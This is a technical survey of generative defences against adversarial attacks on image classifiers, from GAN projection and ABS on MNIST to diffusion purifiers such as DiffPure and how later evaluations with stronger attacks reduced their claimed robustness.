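A defence that replaces an image with the closest output of a generator depends on five assumptions. A better generator would ensure only one of them, that clean images lie near the generator's range. The other four can fail even when the range contains every natural image and nothing else. MNIST makes these failures hard to see. Its pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding each pixel is enough to resist many ℓ∞ attacks. The usual perturbation budget of 0.3 is also large enough to turn some digits into others.

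| Assumption | Does a perfect generator make it true? |
|---|---|
| Clean images lie near the generator's range | Yes |
| Attacked images lie away from the range | No |
| The closest generated image has the right label | Only if the perturbation is small compared with the gap between classes |
| The classifier is right on every image in the range | No |
| The search finds the closest generated image | No |

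### With a perfect generator

A perfect generator can reproduce every clean image, so an exact projection leaves those images unchanged. If the generator is imperfect, projection shifts each clean image by its distance from the nearest image the generator can produce, and better training can shorten that distance. On MNIST the distance is already short, judging by the 99.6% of clean digits that Defense-GAN classified correctly with a long search.

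Attacked images tend to lie outside the generator's range when the attacker ignores the defence, as Stutz and colleagues found with their synthetic letters. But an attacker doesn't have to leave the range, and Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples inside it. Improving the generator doesn't help, because if anything it adds more natural images to the range, including some that the classifier gets wrong.

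The closest generated image can also have the wrong label. Suppose the threes and the eights form two parallel curves, 4 units apart, and the generator produces exactly these curves. An attacker moves a three 2.1 units towards the eights. A person may still see a smudged three, but the closest generated image is now an eight. An exact projection moves the image the remaining 1.9 units to that eight, which increases the total change from 2.1 units to 4.

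"Closest" here means closest in pixel values, which is a poor guide to what people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, edited an ImageNet photograph to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible. They also prove that there is no simple fix, because a distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would solve classification. One could compare a new image with a single labelled example of each class and pick the closest.

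Even when the projection returns an image of the right class, a classifier still has to label it. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) say that projection defences have failed partly because this classifier is as vulnerable as it was before. If natural images vary enough, some natural-looking image will fool it, and an attacker can find an input that the defence projects to that image.

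### Images between the classes

A generator that uses ordinary latent codes can't match the data perfectly if the classes are well separated. The codes usually come from a single Gaussian distribution, which forms one connected cloud. A continuous generator maps a connected cloud to a connected set of images, so if it produces all ten digits, it must also produce images that lie between them. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, prove a version of this for codes drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. If the mixture has fewer parts than the data has separate classes, the generator must give substantial probability to some images that the data almost never contains. The result holds for any training method, but it assumes that the gap between classes is large compared with the noise in the data.

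These bridging images matter because a search can end on one. The classifier was not trained on anything like them, and they may have no correct label.

Jang, Jha and Jha tested this on points in the plane, arranged as two crescents, three spirals or two circles. They moved each point 0.2 away from its curve, then used the projection to try to move it back. With an ordinary generator, the projected points were on average 0.65 from their original positions for the crescents, 1.52 for the spirals and 0.70 for the circles. On the crescents and circles, the projection left points further from their original positions, on average, than the attack had. A second generator, which used one Gaussian per class and learned each class separately, reduced the three average distances to 0.15, 0.44 and 0.18.

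The improvement has two causes that the experiment doesn't separate. The second generator produced fewer bridging points, and its search started once in every class, which avoids getting stuck on the wrong curve. Defense-GAN's random restarts serve the same purpose less reliably. With ten digits, a defender could ensure one start per class by training a generator for each digit. Two-dimensional toy data can't show how often either problem occurs with real images.

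### A limit on every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, asked how robust a classifier could be if a generator produced the images. Their answer applies to every classifier.

They assume that each image is G(z), where z is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, and that G is smooth. In the simplest case, smoothness means that moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much:

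$$\|G(z)-G(z')\| \le L\,\|z-z'\|_2.$$

Let r(x) be the distance from x to the closest generated image that gets a different answer from the classifier. If no class contains more than half of the images, then

$$\Pr\big(r(x)\le\eta\big)\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

For η = 2L, the right-hand side is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135, or about 0.83. So for at least 83% of images, some perturbation of length 2L or less changes the classifier's answer.

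The proof rests on a fact about Gaussian distributions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take any set of codes with a given probability, and enlarge it by adding every code within a distance t. The set that grows least is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Now take a classifier with two equally common answers, A and B. The codes of all B images have probability one half. If these codes form a half-space, enlarging them by t = 2 covers 97.7% of all codes, and any other shape covers at least as much. At most 2.3% of codes therefore belong to A images that are more than 2 away from every B image. The same holds with A and B exchanged, so at least 95% of codes lie within 2 of a code with the other answer. Smoothness then turns a distance of 2 between codes into at most 2L between images. (The simpler formula gives only 83% because its derivation uses a looser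 estimate of the Gaussian's tails.)

More classes make the attacker's task easier. A step of length 1 in the code is enough to change the answer for at least 68% of images when there are two equal classes, and for at least 89% when there are ten, according to the full version of the theorem.

The result is striking only when there are many latent dimensions. A Gaussian code with d dimensions has a typical length of about √d, so a step of 2 is relatively small when d is large. Suppose images have the same average length as codes and L = 1. With 10,000 latent dimensions, a change of 2% of the image's length is enough for most images. With 100 dimensions it is 20%, and with 20, which Bora and colleagues used for MNIST, it is about 45%. The result therefore allows a classifier to be more robust on a dataset that needs few latent dimensions.

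The theorem's best case is a flat boundary in the latent space. Fawzi and colleagues compare a flat boundary with a classifier whose answers form a checkerboard in that space. When each code has 100 numbers, a step of 0.05 changes the answer for over 99% of codes with the checkerboard, but for only 4% with the flat boundary. They conclude that designers should aim for flat boundaries in the latent space, even if those boundaries look complicated in pixel space.

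They also show that two classifiers share many of these perturbations. If the classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images, the 83% falls only to 81% when a single change must alter both answers. This helps explain why an attacker can use a substitute network against a target they can't inspect.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers every way of sorting images into classes, including a person's. It proves that when a smooth generator has long codes, most of its images are close to some image with a different label. A changed label isn't necessarily an error, because a perfect classifier would also change its answer if someone redrew a three until it became an eight. So the theorem doesn't prove that every classifier makes mistakes on small perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues also conclude that if people really are hard to fool with small changes, then smooth generators with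 very long codes are a poor model of natural images.

Much also depends on L, which can be large for a real generator. Fawzi and colleagues estimated the smoothness of GANs with 100 latent numbers, trained on the house numbers of SVHN and on CIFAR-10. They then compared the bound with the perturbations they could find against several classifiers. Each figure is the size of change that is enough for a quarter of the images, as a fraction of the average length of a code or an image:

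| | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the code, bound | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Change to the code, found | 0.0061–0.0066 | 0.0025–0.0036 |
| Change to the image, bound | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Change to the image, found inside the range | 0.031–0.033 | 0.0048–0.0083 |
| Change to the image, found anywhere | 0.0039–0.014 | 0.0002–0.0020 |

In the space of codes, the bound is about two to six times the measured value. In the space of images, it is 11 to 21 times as large for changes inside the generator's range. Most of the extra gap comes from mapping codes to images, because the smoothness condition has to allow for the generator's steepest directions. A change of 36% of an SVHN image's length is clearly visible, so present classifiers could be much more robust before reaching the bound, and it doesn't explain why they are so fragile.

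The numbers are estimates, not guarantees, because Fawzi and colleagues measured smoothness at 100 random codes, using gradient search to look for the most different image near each one. If the search missed a larger change, the true bound is even looser. They also prove a version of the bound for generators that only approximate the real images, but the approximation error adds directly to it. *Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) cites later work that extends a fundamental robustness bound to broader data distributions, along with bounds for generators that take the class as an input.

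### What an exact projection could gain

The same paper contains the best theoretical argument for projection. Suppose x is in the generator's range and x′ is an attacked version of it. The projection of x′ lies within 2‖x′ − x‖ of x, which is the earlier bound on reconstructions for a perfect generator. To change the answer, the attacker must move the projection to an image with a different label, and every such image is at least r(x) away from x. The perturbation must therefore be at least r(x)/2 long.

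An exact projection makes a classifier at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as it is to changes inside the generator's range. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, Fawzi and colleagues found a robustness of 0.0059 to changes inside the range and 0.0002 to arbitrary changes. If these figures are taken at face value, an exact projection would raise the 0.0002 to about 0.003, a fifteenfold gain. PGD training raised it to 0.002.

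That calculation applies to images the generator itself produced, so it assumes a perfect generator as well as an exact search. Projection also can't raise robustness inside the generator's range, where PGD training increased it by about 40%, from 0.0059 to 0.0083. To get more robustness than projection provides, a defender has to improve the classifier on natural-looking images, as training on latent attacks tries to do.

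### How far thresholding gets on MNIST

Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black or pure white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 loses little and removes most small perturbations. With a threshold of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the attacker can flip only pixels whose clean value is between 0.2 and 0.8, which are the grey pixels along the edges of strokes.

Schott and colleagues tested how much this is worth. They trained an ordinary convolutional network on rounded digits, without any adversarial training, and compared it with an undefended network and with the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They ran many attacks on each and counted an image as correct only if every attack of that type failed. Two columns show their own method, ABS, with and without rounding:

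| MNIST test | Undefended | Rounding only | PGD-trained | ABS | ABS with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| Up to 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

Input rounding alone raised accuracy at ε = 0.3 from zero to 64%. The median perturbation needed to fool the rounding network was 0.34, the same as for the PGD-trained one. These results show that a network can get a high ℓ∞ score on MNIST without understanding digits, but they don't prove that PGD training teaches a network to round its inputs.

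Attacks under other norms distinguish the two kinds of robustness. When the attacker could change only 12 pixels, but by any amount, the PGD-trained network did worse than the undefended one. Under ℓ2 attacks, its accuracy was 35%. Mądry and colleagues had tested this network only with PGD and reported a median ℓ2 perturbation above 5. Schott and colleagues found a median of 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses the classifier's final decisions rather than gradients. The early evidence that ℓ∞ training on MNIST also protects against ℓ2 attacks was therefore largely a result of PGD failing to find smaller adversarial perturbations.

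Rounding is a useful baseline for GAN defences as well. Against perturbations transferred from other networks at ε = 0.3, the rounding network kept 85% accuracy. Defense-GAN kept 88.4% to 93.6% under black-box FGSM at the same budget. Its advantage is a few points, though the comparison is rough because the attacks and networks differ. A generator trained on MNIST also produces images whose pixels are mostly black or white, so projecting a greyish attacked digit probably works partly by rounding its pixels. Samangouei and colleagues compared Defense-GAN with MagNet and adversarial training but not with a threshold.

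### One generative model per digit

The method that Schott and colleagues propose, analysis by synthesis (ABS), removes the separate classifier. They train ten variational autoencoders, one on each digit, and keep the ten decoders G_0 to G_9. To classify an image x, ABS asks how well each decoder can reproduce it:

$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal N(z,\sigma_q I)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

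For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes, takes the one with the best score and improves it with 50 gradient steps. The first term of the score rewards a close match to the input, and the second penalises codes that were unusual in training. The classifier then chooses the digit with the highest score. It doesn't use the encoders at this stage, because an attacker could fool an encoder like any other network.

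Defense-GAN runs a similar search but classifies the reconstruction and discards its distance from the image, whereas ABS uses the distances to make the decision. This makes ABS stable against small perturbations, since a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can't change any distance by more than ε. Ignoring the penalty on codes, suppose the right digit's decoder comes within 2 of the image and every other decoder stays at least 5 away. A perturbation shorter than 1.5 can't change which decoder is closest, because the right one would still come within 3.5 and the others would stay more than 3.5 away.

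Schott and colleagues use this argument to derive a lower bound on the perturbation needed, which averages 0.69 over the MNIST test images. The bound holds only if the search has found the closest output of each decoder. They report that repeated searches give nearly the same result, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it.

ABS had the highest accuracy of the five models under ℓ2 attacks, at 80%, and kept 78% when the attacker could change 12 pixels, but it kept only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, while the median ℓ2 perturbation that fooled ABS was 2.3. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 first raised the ℓ∞ accuracy to 77% but halved the ℓ2 accuracy, probably because the attacker then has to move a pixel only from 0 to 0.5 to flip it. The median ℓ2 perturbation fell from 2.3 to 1.3.

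Schott and colleagues also started from random images and changed them until a model classified them as a particular digit with at least 90% confidence. The undefended and PGD-trained networks soon reached that confidence on images that no person could read, whereas ABS reached it only on images that looked like digits.

These results need some caution because the search inside ABS blocks ordinary gradients, as Defense-GAN's does, so weak attacks could again have made the defence look stronger than it is. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this. They estimated gradients numerically, used attacks without gradients and designed an attack for ABS, which moves the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong digit's decoder. That attack left ABS with 85% accuracy under ℓ2, so it was no stronger than the general ones. It left the rounding version with 97%, while all the attacks combined left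 39%, so a better adaptive attack may exist.

Later testing has been limited. Tramèr and colleagues let attacks change 25 pixels and measured 43% accuracy for ABS and 63% for the rounding version, the highest of six models. For ℓ∞, they reused the figures from Schott and colleagues and ran no new attack.

### Perturbations that change the digit

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label, which makes sense only if the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this holds for the perturbation budgets common in MNIST papers.

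They took 100 random test digits and, for each, looked for a training image of another digit that could be made to resemble it by small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. They then moved the test digit as far towards that image as the budget allowed. In a second version of the attack, which limits the number of changed pixels, they used a GAN to judge which candidates looked most like the new digit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

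| Allowed change | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Few pixels (26 on average) | 55% | not reported |

These numbers set a ceiling on how high a sensible robustness score can be. A classifier that always agreed with these people would have to change its answer on at least 21 of the 100 digits at ε = 0.3, so its robust accuracy could be at most 79%. The sample is small, so the true ceiling could be several points higher or lower, but the PGD-trained network's 88% is still above it. Part of that score comes from ignoring changes that turn one digit into another. At ε = 0.4, the handmade images lower the ceiling to about 12%. ATGAN's reported 95.2% at a larger budget of 0.45 is therefore not an achievement, however good the attack used to measure it.

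Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often each model gave the new label that people had chosen:

| Successful changes | Undefended | PGD-trained | ABS | ABS with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 18% | 8% |
| Few pixels | 80% | 56% | 58% | 47% |

The undefended network's labels matched people's most often in every row. The labels from the two models with the best ℓ∞ scores never matched people's at 0.3. In a separate test, agreement with people fell as the PGD training budget grew. The percentages in the first row fit a sample of 21 images, so the difference between ABS and the undefended network is only about four images. ABS had little ℓ∞ robustness to begin with, so its low agreement can't come mainly from ignoring large ℓ∞ changes. It may have labelled some images as a third digit.

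Networks with a mathematical guarantee can have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proof that at least 87% of its test answers stay the same under any change of up to 0.4. On their 100 automatic examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof suggests, but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the label stays the same, while a user wants the label to match what people see.

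Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault because MNIST is so tidy. Its digits are centred and upright, and ambiguous shapes are rare, so a network can rely on clues that happen to work in this dataset. For example, the number of pixels above one half is a poor way to recognise an eight in general, but it predicts eights fairly well in MNIST, and a change of 0.4 per pixel hardly affects it. Training on shifted and rotated digits made networks agree with people more often, though those trained for large perturbation budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

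None of these tests included Defense-GAN. Its projection might do better here, since a three redrawn as a five should still be a five after projection. But then Defense-GAN couldn't reach high robust accuracy at 0.3 either.

### Larger and more varied images

Researchers use much smaller perturbation budgets on colour photographs, so a generator has to reproduce the images more accurately. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A perturbation that shifts each of them by 8/255, or 0.031, has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, compared with 8.4 for a shift of 0.3 on MNIST. If the generator's typical error on clean photographs is more than 0.031 per value, the projection changes the picture more than the attacker did. On MNIST, the error would have to exceed 0.3, almost ten times as much.

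A classifier may tolerate reconstruction errors better than an attack of the same size, since nobody chose the errors to fool it. These errors are a clearer problem for detection. A detector that relies on distance from the generator's range can't detect a perturbation of 1.7 if clean photographs often lie further away than that.

Samangouei and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on digits, clothing and faces but reported no results for CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues attacked it on MNIST because nobody had claimed that Defense-GAN was secure on CIFAR-10. The drop in accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, where grey tones carry more of the information, had already suggested that the MNIST results wouldn't extend to other datasets.

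The clearest measurement of a related method on CIFAR-10 is a preliminary experiment by Schott and colleagues, in which ABS classified only 54% of clean images correctly, compared with 99% on MNIST. They add that ABS scales badly to datasets with many classes, because it uses one autoencoder per class and runs a separate search in each for every image. They expected better generative models to help.

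Others have worked around reconstruction error instead of removing it. Lin and colleagues trained on images that StyleGAN could reproduce exactly, so we don't know from their work how projection would change a new photograph. PixelDefend's output has to stay close to its input, so it couldn't lose much detail on CIFAR-10, but the same limit made it vulnerable to the BPDA attack.

Label-changing perturbations are less of a concern at these smaller budgets, although they don't disappear. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, another ImageNet class, and work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Both budgets are well above the usual 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear in photographs once somebody trains networks that withstand larger changes.

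## Do diffusion models defend better than GANs?

Diffusion models clean complex photographs better than GANs do, but an attacker with accurate gradients can still get past them. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion defence, had a claimed accuracy under attack of 71% on CIFAR-10. Later tests at the same perturbation budget measured 46%, and only 17% when one error in ten tries counted as a successful attack. Diffusion models have been more useful for generating extra images for adversarial training, where the final classifier is an ordinary network without a purification step.

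### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. During training, a program adds a known amount of Gaussian noise to a clean image, and the model learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which starts this process partway through. It first adds noise to the input x′:

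$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon,$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t* rises. The model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Training uses only clean images, and the classifier needs no change.

The main CIFAR-10 test used t* = 0.1, or 100 steps out of 1,000. With the usual noise schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the common perturbation limit of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the largest change allowed to a pixel.

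Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases, but at this noise level they can still be far apart. A perturbation is coordinated across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, while the noise is independent at each one. At full budget the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 3.5 on this scale, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in any one direction, so someone who knew both the clean and the attacked version could nearly always tell which one a noisy image came from. The defence therefore relies on the denoiser to discard what is left of the perturbation after the noise is added.

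### How much noise to add

The model reproduces the input along with its perturbation if too little noise is added, but too much noise hides what the picture showed, and the model may then generate an object of another class.

A second theorem by Nie and colleagues bounds the distance between the cleaned image and the original. With high probability,

$$\|\hat{x}-x\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma,$$

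where γ grows with t* and the constants don't depend on it. The bound is smallest when t* is zero and the defence does nothing. It describes the cost of noise, while the other theorem describes the benefit, and neither gives the best setting.

In their experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best t* was 0.075 for ℓ∞ attacks, 0.1 for ℓ2 attacks and 0.15 for an attack that shifts pixels. On photographs of faces, with an attack budget of 16/255, they used 0.4 and 0.5. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested a stronger ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy peaked at a t* of about 0.2. A defender who tunes t* against a weak attack may therefore add too little noise.

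Another option is to estimate a suitable noise level for each image. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* reports that, on web-shop pages, robustness came from the overall noise level and estimating the level from each image added nothing.

### Diffusion compared with projection

DiffPure and Defense-GAN both train without attacks, so neither assumes a particular attack algorithm or norm. But Defense-GAN's search length and DiffPure's noise level work best when they suit the attack. Nie and colleagues also say that DiffPure can't handle changes in colour, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

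DiffPure is clearly better than Defense-GAN at reproducing complex images. Defense-GAN rebuilds the whole image from a short code, whereas DiffPure starts from the image itself, adds noise, and replaces only what the noise has hidden. A classifier using DiffPure labelled 89.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 54% for ABS, which rebuilds images from short codes as Defense-GAN does.

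Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with purifiers built on StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. The task was to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. The attack combined BPDA, which approximates the purifier's gradient, with averaging over the random draws, at a budget of 16/255:

| Purifier | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, search for the code | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| GAN, encoder followed by search | 99.4% | 26.4% |
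| GAN, encoder only | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.5 | 93.8% | 90.6% |

The two GAN purifiers that used a search had the best clean accuracy and the worst robustness. They probably reproduced the attacked image closely enough to include the perturbation, as Defense-GAN's longest searches seemed to do. DiffPure beat the best GAN method by about 16 points, but BPDA later proved to be a poor test of diffusion purifiers, so the true lead could be smaller.

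An attacker also has to compute gradients differently for the two defences. The exact gradient of Defense-GAN requires differentiating through its search for a latent code. DiffPure applies a denoising network many times, with no inner search, so the attacker can apply the chain rule to each step. The main obstacles are memory, since a simple implementation stores the results of every step, and randomness, since each run draws new noise. In Lee and Kim's experiments, 40 gigabytes of memory could hold at most 20 denoising steps.

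### DiffPure's first results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with full gradients, which earlier work on purifiers had mostly avoided. To save memory, they computed these with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process instead of storing each step. They ran AutoAttack on 512 test images, using gradients averaged over 20 random draws.

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% accuracy for DiffPure with a 28-layer WideResNet, a common type of classifier. The best adversarially trained network of the same design that used no extra real images reached 65.2%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.9% and adversarial training reached 37.9%.

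They also tested several kinds of attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier. Perceptual adversarial training was the earlier method aimed at unseen attacks:

| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1.0 | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure had the highest accuracy in every column, although it was not trained on any of these attacks. If the figures were right, it would have come close to what Defense-GAN was meant to achieve.

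### Inaccurate gradients

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on how accurately a computer solves the equation. Lee and Kim replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can store them all and differentiate through them directly. This gives the gradient of a slightly different purifier, but it made the attack much stronger. With PGD averaged over random draws, DiffPure's accuracy on the 28-layer classifier was 74.4% when the attack used the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used the surrogate.

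Testing with AutoAttack had also made DiffPure look more robust. When Lee and Kim ran AutoAttack with the surrogate's gradients, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy, almost 17 points more than under PGD. AutoAttack is strong against deterministic classifiers but evidently less effective against a defence whose answers change from run to run.

BPDA was weaker still and left 81.5%. It assumes that a purifier barely changes its input. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this is nearly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers make structured changes even to clean images, so the approximation fits them badly. The paper also suggests that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often weaken a perturbation by smoothing it.

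The surrogate hurt GDMP even more. GDMP is a version of DiffPure that pulls the image back towards the input while removing noise. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% under the surrogate. Without the pull, accuracy under the surrogate was 38.4%. A pull based on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but lowered robust accuracy to 6.9%. Keeping the output close to the input presumably also preserved more of the perturbation.

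The ℓ2 result held up better. At a budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.6% for the 28-layer classifier, and Lee and Kim measured 79.5% with PGD. So DiffPure seems to protect against some ℓ2 attacks without training on them, although Lee and Kim did not repeat the test at a budget of 1.0.

Others improved the attack further. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes gradients one segment at a time to save memory and adds a loss on the partly cleaned images. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes another diffusion purifier, tested DiffPure with a more compute-intensive attack and measured 45.8%, compared with the 71.3% originally claimed and the 51.1% that Lee and Kim found. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the early gains as overestimated.

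### Testing more than one purification

DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so the same attacked image can get the right label on one run and the wrong one on the next. Most early evaluations purified the finished attack only once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) object that this ignores an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. An image that gets the right label in 90% of runs will usually pass a single test, but its chance of passing ten in a row is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

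In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) addressed this problem and found further errors in the gradients. Because of rounding, some earlier programs used slightly different time steps when running the purifier and when differentiating through it. Others averaged over too few random draws, or left out part of the gradient in guided purifiers such as GDMP. With these errors corrected, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 62.1% to 48.1% even when they purified each attacked image only once.

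They then counted an image as correct only if all ten purifications gave the right label. They also tried a majority vote over ten purifications, which they recommend as a better way to use the defence. These are DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a 70-layer WideResNet:

| Evaluation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original claim | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, surrogate gradients | 51.1% |
| *ADBM*, more expensive attack | 45.8% |
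| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten correct | 17.2% |

The strictest count is harsh, but randomness alone doesn't explain the result, because 89.1% of clean images passed all ten tests. Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. A spammer usually can, but a login system can block someone after a few failures. The majority vote is a fairer measure of what a careful defender could achieve, and by that measure DiffPure still scores more than 30 points below its original claim.

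Kassis and colleagues also explain this with a theorem. The denoiser is a neural network with exploitable errors, and the attacker's gradient passes through it at every step. A well-chosen input can therefore steer the denoiser's outputs towards images that the classifier gets wrong, without changing the denoiser's weights. This contradicts the argument by supporters of diffusion purification that the denoiser always moves an image towards natural ones, so an attacker could only try to evade it. The theorem doesn't predict how far accuracy will fall, which only experiments can show.

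### Smooth changes to the image

Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in different directions, and added noise hides such fine patterns well. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. It limits LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's internal features, to a threshold that earlier work had used to keep changes hard to notice. It has no ℓ∞ budget.

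This attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 3.1% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. Accuracy was 0.8% when DiffPure was combined with an adversarially trained classifier. These figures aren't comparable with those at 8/255, since the attack may change pixels by more than that. But they are relevant to unseen attacks, because DiffPure's main promised advantage was that it would work without knowing the kind of change in advance.

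### Newer diffusion defences

Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier, which cleans each image eight times, with less noise in the early rounds than in the later ones, and combines ten such runs. Under their PGD attack, it raised accuracy on the 28-layer classifier from DiffPure's 46.8% to 55.8%, still about ten points below adversarial training. On ImageNet, it beat the best adversarially trained network they tested, 42.2% to 39.1%.

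MimicDiffusion builds the cleaned image entirely from noise and uses the input only to guide the process. Its reported accuracy was 92.7%. Kassis and colleagues point out that the gradient of the guidance needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original attack therefore used a gradient that lacked essential parts. When the attack used the correct gradient, accuracy under a majority vote was 25.8%.

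Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, return to optimisation. At each step, they add a lot of noise to one copy of the image and a little to another, then denoise both. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse version u_c with the broad structure, and the lightly noised one gives a fine version u_f with more detail. The image then moves towards

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

A γ above 1 exaggerates the detail the coarse version lost. At γ = 1.5, which worked best against ℓ∞ attacks, this restores features the classifier needs. Accuracy under attack fell from 87.0% to 55.8% at γ = 3.

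The best version of the defence kept 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, but the attacker used a shortcut to compute the gradient. When AutoAttack differentiated through the whole process, the two-copy version's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 71.1%. A hybrid version kept 87.5%, and 90.1% under the smooth attack that had defeated DiffPure.

The hybrid's results are promising but not yet convincing, because they come from its designers' own tests, on 128 images for AutoAttack and 64 at a time for the smooth attack. Lee and Kim had also found AutoAttack weaker than PGD against random purifiers. The hybrid includes a model of perturbations trained on attacked images, so it now needs examples of attacks. Without that model, the two-copy version kept only 69.2% under ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5. An extra term that makes the coarse and fine versions agree raised this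 to 89.0%, but Wesego and Rooshenas say a defender must choose these settings carefully for each threat model.

### Diffusion with a guarantee

A diffusion model can also support randomised smoothing, which provides a mathematical guarantee. The defence adds noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label's true probability under the noise is at least p, no perturbation can change the answer as long as its ℓ2 length is below

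$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so the defender puts a denoiser in front. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues took this approach with a diffusion model in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023).

The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function and makes no assumption about how well either works. A bad denoiser lowers p, and therefore the guaranteed distance, but it can't make the guarantee false. The guarantee also holds whether or not an attacker can compute gradients.

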